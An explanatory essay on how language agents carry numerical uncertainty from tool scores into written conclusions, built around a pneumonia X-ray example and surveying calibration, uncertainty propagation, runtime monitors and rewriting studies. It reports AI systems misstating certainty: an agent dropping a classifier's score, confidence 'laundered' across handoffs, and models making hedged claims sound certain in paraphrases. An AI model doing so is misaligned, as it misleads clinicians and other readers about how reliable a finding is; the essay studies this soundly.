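# How language agents should carry numerical uncertainty from tool outputs into their written conclusions

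## What a tool's number says and how a written conclusion can lose it

A language agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, choosing at each step whether to write something or use an outside tool. In a tool call, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, other software runs the tool, and the model reads what comes back, called the tool return, before its next step. The tool return often includes a tool score, which is a number for how likely or how precise the result is, such as a classifier's probability or the range around a forecast. At the end, the agent writes a conclusion in prose, and many readers see only that prose.

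*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) connects OpenAI's model GPT-4o to a set of tools for reading chest X-rays, including a classifier that scores a scan for 18 conditions. In the paper's sample dialogue, a user asks for the main disease on a scan. The classifier returns 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and the agent replies that the scan "shows clear signs of pleural effusion". The reply omits the 95% score and doesn't mention atelectasis, though the user did ask only for the main disease. The dialogue is there to explain the system, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. The MedRAX interface also displays the tool outputs, so an attentive user can find the score there, but someone who receives only the written reply can't.

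In a simpler invented case, an image classifier returns a 0.72 probability of pneumonia with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.82, and the agent has to write a one-line note for the patient's record.

### Kinds of tool score

The 0.72 is a class probability, which describes a group of similar patients. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how a doctor might explain such a figure to a patient, as the number of people out of 100 with the same characteristics who would have the outcome. Here, about 72 of the 100 would have pneumonia. The number does not mean that the disease is 72% advanced, and it cannot be used to tell whether this patient is one of the 72.

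Some scores look like probabilities but aren't. *TorchXRayVision* (2021) describes the software library behind MedRAX's classifier, including an optional rescaling of the model's raw output. For each disease, the developers find the threshold *t* that best separates sick from healthy patients on held-out scans (the one with the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate). A raw output *x* up to *t* becomes *x*/(2*t*), and anything above *t* becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)/(2(1 − *t*)). This puts the threshold at 0.5. If *t* is 0.10, a raw output of 0.50 becomes 0.72. The developers call this step calibration, but it doesn't ensure that 72 out of 100 patients with that score have the disease. An agent that reports such a score as "72% probability of pneumonia" therefore misstates what it means, even though the number is copied correctly.

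The interval shows how far the 0.72 would move if the developers had trained the model on another sample of the same size. Riley and colleagues give the example of CRASH, a prediction tool for head injuries, which puts one hypothetical 54-year-old's risk of a bad outcome at 0.59, with an interval of 0.477 to 0.693. A narrow interval does not make the outcome any more certain. If the pneumonia classifier had returned 0.72 with no spread at all, 28 of the 100 patients would still be free of pneumonia. This kind of interval also does not account for mislabelled training scans, or for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data. A prediction interval, by contrast, gives a range for the outcome itself. For example, a forecasting tool might return a 90% prediction interval of 410 to 530 admissions next week. An agent changes the claim if it reports this as the range for the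 *average* week.

A tool may return a conformal prediction set instead of a number. This is a list of labels with a coverage level, such as {pneumonia, atelectasis} at 90%. The developers take labelled scans that the model did not train on and choose a cut-off score that the true label meets at least 90% of the time. For a new scan, the tool returns every label that meets the cut-off. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner, KnowNo, that acts when its set contains one action and asks a person for help when it contains several.

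When a conformal prediction tool returns the set "pneumonia or atelectasis" with 90% coverage, the 90% describes the procedure, averaged over many patients and many possible calibration samples. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) therefore treats it as a mistake to write "there is a 90% chance that this patient has pneumonia or atelectasis". Suppose 80% of patients are under 70 and the sets catch the true label for 95% of them, but for only 70% of older patients. Overall coverage is still 90%, but that figure is far too high for an 80-year-old. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of such uneven coverage, and of an unusual batch of data that spoils coverage for nearly every later case. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) stresses that the guarantee holds however poor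 the underlying model is, so it is not evidence of a good classifier. The set also doesn't rank its members by likelihood. The tool return supports a clumsier conclusion, "pneumonia or atelectasis, from a procedure that includes the right answer for 90% of patients".

Last, a reliability rating, such as "this classifier is right on 80% of scans", describes a source's record, not the case in hand. The 80% is an average over easy and hard scans, and this scan may be either. Published agents rarely seem to receive such ratings. *CalVerT* (2026) does something similar by giving question-answering agents two signals at every turn, one for confidence and one for how well the evidence so far supports the answer. The agents made fewer redundant moves and reached a better balance of accuracy and cost. But those signals are about the agent's own work in progress, and the agents use them to decide what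 to do next, not how to word a conclusion.

### Three notes about one scan

Here are three notes the agent might write.

- "The image classifier gives a 72% probability of pneumonia (95% interval 60% to 82%)."
- "Very likely pneumonia."
- "The scan shows pneumonia."

The note with the figures preserves the tool score. "Very likely pneumonia" distorts it. The phrase is still a hedge, meaning wording that makes the text sound less sure, but most readers probably take it to mean more than 72%. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" distorts the score in the other direction, because it is far too weak for 0.72. "The scan shows pneumonia" drops the score.

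If the classifier's probabilities are sound, an agent that writes "the scan shows pneumonia" for each of 100 patients at 0.72 will be wrong about 28 of them. Worse, those notes will look exactly like its notes for patients at 0.99, so a doctor has no way to pick out the ones to check. (The same loss can happen between two programs, where Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give it the name in their title.)

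Keeping the 72% but leaving out the interval is a milder loss, though it can matter near a decision threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 0.05 or more. The fitted model gives 0.051, so he should have the biopsy, but averaging over the uncertainty in the model's parameters gives 0.047, which is below his threshold. If the doctor treats the pneumonia patient at any probability above 0.5, the whole interval is above the threshold and omitting it changes little. But the reader needs the interval if the doctor's threshold is 0.7, which is close to the estimate.

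One reason to leave intervals out is that many patients already find a probability hard to interpret on its own. Riley and colleagues do not recommend presenting the uncertainty around it to patients by default, but they do want it readily available to the health professional. A note in the record is mostly for professionals, so the case for keeping the interval looks stronger in this example.

### Calibration and ranking

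So far we have taken the 0.72 at face value. Whether we should depends on the tool's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the tool is calibrated, about 72% of the scans it scores at 0.72 turn out to be pneumonia cases. The invented counts below show two tools scoring the same 300 scans.

| Scans | With pneumonia | Tool A's score | Tool B's score |
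|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Tool A is calibrated, but tool B is not, since only 40 in 100 of the scans it scores at 0.72 show pneumonia. Both tools put the scans in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, about 0.77. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it, with ties counted as half. Because AUROC depends only on order, a developer could raise all of tool B's scores further without changing its AUROC, as long as the scans stayed in the same order.

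This is a problem for an agent because developers tend to publish the ranking figure. Systematic reviews cited in the medical-statistics article *Calibration* found that researchers assess calibration far less often than ranking. A high AUROC in a tool's documentation doesn't justify treating an output of 0.72 as a frequency.

Well-calibrated risk scores can also have a low AUROC. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people whose scores were perfectly calibrated, so that 25% of those scored at 25% had the event. When the scores followed a bell curve around the middle, the AUROC was only 0.67, which many researchers would call poor. When the scores were bunched near 0 and 1, it rose to 0.93, although they were no better calibrated. When van Dalen instead assigned the event to everyone above a cut-off and no one below it, the AUROC was a perfect 1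 but the calibration was terrible.

With enough labelled scans, a developer can correct tool B's scores by mapping 0.45 to 0.12, 0.72 to 0.40 and 0.95 to 0.72, but this kind of mapping can't fix poor ranking. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated one agent's stated chances of success, the calibration error nearly vanished, but the forecasts became almost the same for every task. The agent writing the note needs a tool that ranks well, so that the score separates sick patients from healthy ones, and is calibrated, so that "72%" is the right probability to report.

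### The tool's score and the agent's own probability

A note can include two different probabilities for the pneumonia. One is the tool's output, reported as "the classifier gives 72%". The other is the agent's own probability after weighing all its evidence, including the patient's history and what it knows about the classifier. The two can differ a great deal without either being an error.

Suppose the developers calibrated the classifier on scans of which half showed pneumonia, and the agent works in a clinic where one scan in ten does. A probability of 0.72 corresponds to odds of 0.72/0.28, or about 2.57 to 1. Since the starting odds in the calibration scans were even, the image multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 2.57. In the clinic the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the image raises them to about 0.29 to 1, which is a probability of 0.22. This assumes that pneumonia looks the same on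 scans in both places. The agent could then write, "The classifier gives 72%, but allowing for how rare pneumonia is here, the probability is nearer 22%."

Faithfulness means something different for each half of that sentence. The attributed score is faithful if it names the right tool and matches the condition, number and interval that the tool returned. Checking this doesn't require knowing whether the patient is ill. "The classifier gives 72%" is a faithful report even when the classifier is tool B.

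The agent's own probability can't be checked against a line in the tool return, so its wording is faithful if it sounds as sure as the agent is. Measuring this requires an estimate of the agent's confidence and a score for the wording. *MetaFaith* (2025) has a language model score the wording by rating a statement's assertiveness from 0 to 1, with "this is certainly the case" placed above "this might be the case". Faithful wording can still express a bad estimate, and only outcomes can show whether the 22% is correct.

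A note can mislead readers when it doesn't distinguish the tool's output from the agent's own estimate. If a classifier gives 72% and the agent writes "Pneumonia is 72% likely" without mentioning the classifier, a reader will take the number as the agent's considered view. Writing "the classifier gives 22%" misreports the tool's output, even though 22% may be the better estimate of the patient's risk.

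The statements an agent can honestly make depend partly on what it has seen. In *CXReasonAgent* (2026), the language model has no direct access to the X-ray. Its tools measure the image, apply a clinical criterion and return the evidence with a conclusion, which the model then explains. Such an agent can only report what its tools found in the image. *CXRAgent* (2025) checks each tool's confidence against visual evidence before making a diagnosis, so it has some basis for its own judgment.

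An agent probably cannot judge a tool's reliability from the probabilities its own language model assigns to the text the tool returns. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), which separates the uncertainty of an agent's actions from the uncertainty of what it observes, tested this approach on simulated customer-service conversations. The agent's model assigned the customer's messages markedly different probabilities from those assigned by the model that had produced them. The test concerned customers and not tools, but a classifier is even less like a language model than a simulated customer is. An agent therefore needs tool B's record to know that a 0.72 from that tool means 40 in 100.

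### What research on agents has covered

Most work on uncertainty in agents deals with the steps before a tool returns its result. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, January 2026) surveys how language models use uncertainty to steer their own behaviour, and describes three main approaches to tool use. In the earliest, the model drafts an answer and calls a tool only if it is unsure of the draft. Later work trains the model to recognise where its knowledge ends, and a third line calibrates the confidence signal that triggers the call. All three concern *whether* to call a tool. The survey concludes that most methods do not address how to handle uncertainty or error in the tool's output, and leaves that to future work. In the pneumonia case, these methods would help the agent decide whether to run the classifier, but would not help once it returned 0.72.

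A month later, Oh and colleagues also left the question of how far to trust tool outputs outside their framework, suggesting formal theories of belief and imprecise probability as places to start. By August, Lin and colleagues, whose literature search ran to July 2026, could cite recent methods that estimate confidence in tool outputs and others that verify whether a reported call took place. They also cite one that adjusts the hedging in an answer to fit the retrieved documents. This last method is the closest to the agent's problem with its note, but it starts from passages of text rather than a number.

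## What theory says about uncertainty in a chain of calls

The 0.72 in the pneumonia example came from a single tool call, and we assumed that the classifier had the right patient's scan. An agent often reaches a score like this through earlier steps that could have gone wrong. Suppose it first searches the hospital's image archive, and there is a 0.9 probability that the scan it retrieves belongs to this patient. The agent then has to work out how the doubt about the search affects the probability of pneumonia. Calculating the uncertainty in a final result from the uncertainty in earlier steps is called uncertainty propagation.

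### One uncertain step feeding the next

The agent has either the right scan or the wrong one. By the law of total probability, we can take the probability of pneumonia in each case, weight it by how likely that case is, and add the two:

P(pneumonia) = P(right scan) × P(pneumonia | right scan) + P(wrong scan) × P(pneumonia | wrong scan)

If the agent has the right scan, the patient's probability of pneumonia is 0.72, assuming the classifier is calibrated for this clinic. If it has the wrong scan, the score describes another patient, and the agent can use only the clinic's pneumonia rate of 0.10. The probability that the scan is the right one is 0.9, so the overall probability of pneumonia is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.658.

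A doctor who treats at any probability above 0.7 would treat at 0.72 but not at 0.658. If we take the 0.9 and the 0.10 as exact, the interval also shifts, from 0.60 to 0.82 down to 0.55 to 0.75.

The 0.9 has to be the agent's probability after it has seen everything, including the score. If the patient has a high fever and a bad cough but the scan scores 0.01, the low score is some evidence that the search returned the wrong scan.

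Multiplying 0.9 by 0.72 gives 0.648, the probability that the scan is the right one *and* the patient has pneumonia. This is lower than the overall probability of pneumonia because it leaves out cases where the patient has pneumonia but the agent retrieved someone else's scan. The error is only 0.01 here because pneumonia is rare in this clinic. On a ward where 40% of patients have it, the error would be 0.04.

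For a longer chain, we apply the same rule at every step. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the output of step *t* is right, *a* the probability that a step comes out right when its input was right, and *b* the probability that it comes out right even though its input was wrong. Then:

*p*ₜ = *a* × *p*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)

Multiplying step confidences amounts to setting *b* to zero.

### Why multiplying step confidences fails

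Suppose a run starts from a correct input and each step has *a* = 0.95. With *b* = 0, the probability that the tenth output is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the agent recovers from an inherited mistake half the time, so that *b* = 0.5, the probability is about 0.91. Agents do recover, for example by retrying a failed call or changing the plan, and Lin and colleagues note that the product rule doesn't apply to agents that can do this.

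Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can ask the user a question or query a database, and the answer may remove doubt that built up earlier. A formula that only accumulates uncertainty will miss this. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because in their customer-service tests the average uncertainty of an agent's actions failed to separate successful runs from failed ones. For telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs.

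Multiplying step confidences also gives the wrong probability when errors are dependent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that depend on the same fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds with probability 0.5, so a stated confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. In general, the probability that both steps succeed is the product plus the covariance of their outcomes, which can't be calculated from the step confidences alone. The covariance is +0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second.

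A misspelt name could do the same thing in the clinic, by spoiling both the image search and the search for the patient's history. Lin and colleagues found that step errors were indeed coupled in real agent runs. Using a different model for each step may not remove the dependence, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. (The same dependence matters when an agent combines parallel reports.)

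### When to depart from the tool's score

The 0.658 relies on the 0.72 being right for this clinic. If the agent knows the score came from the miscalibrated tool B, it should use that tool's observed rate of 0.40 in the formula, which gives 0.37. If the score instead needs the earlier correction for how rare pneumonia is in this clinic, the 0.72 becomes 0.22, and the formula gives 0.21.

An agent needs a large enough record of past cases before it overrides a tool's score. If 40 of 100 scans showed pneumonia, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.30 to 0.50, which excludes the tool's score of 0.72. If 2 of 5 scans did, the observed rate is also 0.40, but the interval is about 0.05 to 0.85, so the agent has little reason to override the score. The record also has to come from similar patients.

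Sometimes the agent won't know which tool produced the score. If tool A and tool B were equally likely before the agent saw the score, they remain equally likely afterwards, because both give 0.72 to a third of their scans. The agent can then apply total probability again and use 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.56.

This arithmetic is simple, but it requires a meaningful probability from every component. Lin and colleagues describe a proposal for agents in which each component outputs a full probability distribution and the controlling software combines these distributions consistently. None of the agent systems they surveyed does this.

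### UProp and SAUP

Most published methods estimate how likely a whole run is to have gone wrong, and they work from the agent's own hesitation. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of each decision into an intrinsic part and an inherited part, which they call extrinsic. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the agent would always make the same decision and grows as its choices spread out. For task *x* and decision *y*ₜ at step *t*:

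H(*y*ₜ | *x*) = H(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) + Σᵢ I(*y*ₜ ; *y*ᵢ | *y*ᵢ₊₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

The H term on the right is the intrinsic part, which is how uncertain the current decision remains once the earlier ones are fixed. The sum is the inherited part, which adds up the mutual information between the current decision and each earlier one. Mutual information is how much knowing the earlier decision reduces uncertainty about the current one.

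Say the archive holds scans for two patients called J. Smith, and the agent opens each one in half of its runs. It always writes "pneumonia" after opening one and "clear" after opening the other. The choice of scan fully determines the note, so the note's intrinsic uncertainty is zero. Across runs, the two notes are equally likely, and all of that uncertainty is inherited from the choice of scan, so a method that examined only the last step would miss it.

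Calculating the mutual information exactly would mean exploring every branch of every possible run. UProp approximates it as follows.

1. At the first step, the software samples ten possible decisions from the model, picks one at random and carries it out.
2. It repeats this at each later step, given the decisions already taken, until the agent returns an answer. The result is one complete run with untaken alternatives at every step.
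3. It estimates the intrinsic uncertainty of each step from the probabilities that the model gives the ten samples.
4. It estimates the inherited uncertainty by comparing the alternatives at earlier steps with the decision taken there. Very different alternatives add a lot, and near-identical ones add almost nothing.
5. It adds the two parts over all steps, corrects for the length of the run and averages over ten runs.

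The estimate in step 4 doesn't use the later decision. Duan and colleagues justify this by assuming that similar earlier decisions lead to similar later ones. But the software compares decisions by matching their text, so an agent that wavers between differently worded searches will get a high uncertainty score even if they all return the same scan.

Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five language models, using AUROC to measure how well its scores ranked wrong answers above right ones. On operating-system tasks, UProp averaged 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven single-step methods, whose scores were averaged over each run. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts, it averaged 0.628, compared with 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered AUROC by 4 to 7 points on the operating-system tasks, so that part does seem to help. The gains over single-step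 methods are modest given how much sampling UProp needs.

A more basic problem for our purposes is that Duan and colleagues assume the agent's decisions fully determine what its tools return, so their formula has no term for an uncertain tool return. The classifier's 0.72 would enter only as text that the model reads.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, use a single run and give some steps more weight than others. If *U*ᵢ is the uncertainty of step *i*, based on the probabilities of the words the model wrote, and *W*ᵢ is the weight, the score for a run of *N* steps is:

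*U* = √( (1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*W*ᵢ*U*ᵢ)² )

For two steps with uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.6 and equal weights of 1, the score is 0.45. Doubling the weight of the more uncertain step raises the score to 0.86. Doubling that weight again would raise the score above 1, so the score can be used to rank runs but isn't a probability that an agent could put in a note.

The weights depend on how far the run has drifted from the question and how closely each tool return matches the action that produced it. Zhao and colleagues feed these two distances to a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of measurements. Here the states are "on track", "moderately off" and "highly off". People must label example runs by hand to train the model.

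On StrategyQA, SAUP achieved an AUROC of 0.787 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 0.599 for the best single-step method. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several sources, SAUP scored 0.778 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.772 for the best single-step method and 0.785 for a plain geometric mean of the step uncertainties. Using every step therefore seems to help fairly reliably, but the learned weights help only sometimes.

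These results may not carry over to other set-ups. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested SAUP and UProp in November 2026 on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the test, one agent passes its candidate answers to a second agent, which then receives new evidence. On StrategyQA, both methods scored between 0.46 and 0.52, about what guessing would give. This wasn't a replication, and the researchers were promoting a competing method, but the drop from 0.787 is large.

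### Bayesian networks and graphs of agents

A Bayesian network gives a probability of success. It is a diagram in which each step is a node, arrows run from each step to the steps that depend on it, and a table gives each node's probability for every combination of its inputs.

Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, built a Bayesian network for a group of agents that model insurance risk. A calibration function, estimated from earlier runs, converts the probabilities of an agent's words into an estimate of its chance of success. An AND gate then combines the steps, so the workflow passes only if modelling, review and explanation all pass. In one example, most steps had an estimated chance of success of about 80%, and the estimate for the whole workflow was 55%.

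Custers and Aslansefat ran the agents ten times on clean data and then on 20 datasets they deliberately altered, for instance by deleting values or adding noise.

| Model running the agents | Clean runs that succeeded | Network's estimate, clean data | Network's estimate, altered data | Alterations the agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 65% |
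| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 90% |

The estimates hardly changed when the data were altered, and they were highest for the model that missed the most problems. On clean data they were lower than the success rates for all three models, though ten runs is a small sample. The estimates may be low because the reviewing agent can send work back for revision, while the network has no feedback loops and uses only the final accepted output of each stage. Custers and Aslansefat describe the network as a monitor, not a proof that the output is correct, which seems right.

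*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of gate to agents that plan, retrieve documents and answer questions. On HotpotQA, the network's AUROC was about 0.72, close to UProp's, and its average calibration error was 0.11 to 0.14. On StrategyQA, the calibration error was 0.48 to 0.49 because the network predicted failure for many questions that the agents answered correctly.

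The recursion above suggests part of the explanation. StrategyQA has yes/no answers, so an agent with a faulty plan still has a roughly even chance of being right (*b* ≈ 0.5), but the gate assumes *b* = 0. Donaldson and colleagues also point out that the gate can't give less weight to an unreliable signal. On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's signals were no better than guessing, and the answering agent's signal alone ranked errors better than the full network did.

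Other methods handle agents that read and revise each other's answers. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) follows uncertainty over a graph of who read what, since an agent can look confident in an answer that rests on a colleague's mistake. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, take the log-probability of each agent's answer as its confidence and update it in every round of discussion:

new running confidence = (1 − *w*) × old running confidence + *w* × confidence in the revised answer

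The weight *w* is larger when the colleagues whose answers the agent read were more confident than it was. Suppose an agent's running confidence is −20 and its one colleague's is −10, where closer to zero means more confident. Then *w* is 0.62. If the revised answer has a confidence of −12, the new running confidence is about −15. The uncertainty of the whole system is minus the average running confidence over all agents and rounds.

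With Llama 4 Scout, UMAS reached an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the best existing method. With GPT-4o mini, it reached 0.74, compared with 0.65. Averaging all the answers without the weights accounts for more than half of each gain. The method needs access to word probabilities. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't detect an error that all the agents share with high confidence, which is more likely when their errors are correlated.

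All of these methods calculate a number outside the language model. That number affects the agent's note only if a developer passes it to the agent or sets a rule for using it.

### Confidence laundering

In *Confidence Laundering*, Shi and colleagues argue that the main problem lies in the handoff, where one component's output becomes the next component's input. Estimating uncertainty at each step doesn't help the next component if the estimate isn't passed on.

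Their example is an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case it assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query both times, so the search tool receives identical text. Nothing the tool could calculate from that text would distinguish the confident choice from the near-tie.

Shi and colleagues add that the format of a handoff can make a weak decision look sound. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a value in a structured field looks as if somebody has checked it. The next component may then rely on it too much, which is what they mean by laundering.

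The mathematical point is correct for a component that sees only the decision. A component that also has the question and the evidence can estimate the risk itself. Shi and colleagues discuss this as an alternative to their proposal and agree that such re-estimation is useful and often necessary. They argue, however, that it comes after the handoff and can't fully recover the information the first component had.

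In one of their two experiments, they measured how overconfident several language models were in an upstream result, with and without an uncertainty signal attached. The signal reduced overconfidence in every model, which supports passing on some kind of signal but doesn't show which kind is best.

The other experiment compares kinds of signal. A small language model, Qwen-1.5B, answered HotpotQA questions by writing a query, reading web search results and giving an answer. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They labelled a question as high uncertainty if its answers were spread over many groups. A separate predictor then tried to recover the label from what the first agent passed on.

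| What the agent passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and a single score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and the model's hidden state | 0.874 | 0.893 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a single score loses too much information and that agents should pass on a signal taken from the hidden state, which is the list of numbers inside the model as it produces its answer.

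### Is a single number enough?

The 0.667 shows that the particular score in the test was a poor one, not that a single number is too little. The label that the predictor had to recover was set by applying a threshold to the entropy of the 20 answers. If the first agent had passed on that entropy, the predictor could have recovered the label almost perfectly. A single number would also have been enough for the hidden-state result, because AUROC measures how well *one score* ranks the questions. The first agent could run the predictor itself and send its output as a single number, and the AUROC would still be 0.874.

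The accuracy figures also need care. In the researchers' analysis of question difficulty, about 79% of questions counted as high uncertainty. If the comparison used the same labels, a predictor that always answered "high" would have matched the accuracy of the description in words.

The pneumonia example provides a better argument for their claim. A probability of 0.658 could come from a doubtful search followed by a score of 0.72, or from a certain match followed by a score of 0.658. In the first case, checking the name on the scan would move the probability up to 0.72 or down to 0.10. In the second, the check would not change the probability. A reader who sees only "66%" can't tell whether the check is worth making. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a score can show that an output is risky without showing why or what to do about it.

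But the reader can make that choice from two labelled numbers, without a hidden state: "The scan is 90% likely to be this patient's, and the classifier gives it a 72% probability of pneumonia." Shi and colleagues accept that scores and written explanations remain useful when the risk is simple or easy to put into words, and they don't claim that one kind of signal is best everywhere.

The LProp experiments are a stronger test of hidden states because they measure whether the receiving agent reaches the right answer. The first agent passes on its candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed piece of hidden state. A small trained network then revises the weights as new evidence arrives. With Qwen3-8B, this method produced more correct final answers on all four question sets than passing only the probabilities or a text summary of up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). So hidden states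 can contain useful information beyond the candidates' probabilities, at least when a developer trains the receiver to use them.

Shi and colleagues state that the method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out models that a developer can reach only through a text interface. Changing the model may also mean retraining the added parts. The models tested were small. The researchers chose Qwen-1.5B because a stronger model might have been stable on too many questions to provide a mix of labels. The size of the gap may therefore differ for the much larger models that now run most agents.

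An X-ray classifier differs from an agent choosing a query because it already returns its uncertainty as a number, 0.72, which the agent can copy into its note. A doctor can't read a hidden state, and Shi and colleagues themselves recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the result. Even if the agents exchange hidden states, the patient's record will contain words and numbers, which can change each time a model rewrites them.

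## Rewriting experiments on hedges and stated probabilities

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models change how certain a text sounds in a rewrite that should have kept its meaning. The paper's term for this is certainty distortion. For example, an agent's note might say "possible pneumonia", and another model might later shorten the patient's record for a discharge letter. If the letter says "pneumonia", the second model has made the claim more certain without new evidence.

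One example comes from a real chest X-ray report. The radiologist gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the model Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD outright. The source texts in these experiments contain hedges rather than tool scores, so the results apply to the pneumonia note only after the agent has put the 0.72 into words.

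### Comparing the certainty of two texts

Let *c*(*x*) be the expressed certainty of a text on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original text *x* and its rewrite *y*, the change is:

δ = *c*(*y*) − *c*(*x*)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It is the sum of the share that raise certainty (δ > 0) and the share that lower it (δ < 0). A barely noticeable change counts as much as a large one.

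δ is hard to estimate. Belem and colleagues first tried existing classifiers that score one text at a time, but the scores barely changed when a text became more certain. When a sentence changed from "suggested" to "strongly support", one classifier's score rose from 0.997 to 0.999. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly.

1. The judge reads the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which.
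2. It reasons about the signs of certainty in each text, then picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. The software repeats the comparison with the texts swapped, because models can favour whichever text comes first or second.
4. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the software keeps the weaker answer. If they favour different texts, it counts the pair as a tie.

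To validate the judge, 129 annotators rated pairs from a pool of 240. Their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so two readers will often disagree about which text sounds more certain. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator against the other annotators. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the average reader, though not for any particular doctor.

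In an early test, the judge detected 99 of 100 rewrites that deliberately lowered certainty and 91 of 100 that deliberately raised it. But it also reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, so some of the small distortions in the main results may be noise.

### How often a single rewrite changes certainty

Belem and colleagues had five models each paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist might, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that raised or lowered the certainty of the original sentence.

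| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

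Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it roughly equally often. On radiology text, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a change. If we count only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, the rate for news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. With one of the older classifiers as the judge, the rate for paraphrased radiology sentences falls to 6–13%. So the tendency to raise certainty seems fairly robust, but the headline figure of "up to 75%" includes many slight changes.

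Larger models also changed the certainty of claims when they rewrote news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, while GPT-5.4 did so in 46.1%, no better than its nano version. The direction of the changes also varied. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31%, so a developer who assumes that every model overstates certainty would correct GPT-5.4 in the wrong direction.

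Human journalists change certainty too. Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to published news versions of the scientific findings, and it flagged a change in 23.9% of them, about half the rate for the best model. They don't treat this as a controlled comparison, because the journalists had more context and different goals.

They also tested whole documents, using 500 academic abstracts and 800 radiology reports. The judge first matched each claim in the rewrite to a claim in the original, but the researchers haven't validated this step against human ratings. Models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims in abstracts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In radiology reports they changed only 2% to 5%, perhaps partly because most sentences there are plain descriptions with no hedge. A finding that the rewrite leaves out has no match, so it doesn't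 count as a distortion.

### Possible causes

Models may raise certainty partly because they cut words, including hedges. Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, but several models also raised it in 45% to 55% of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

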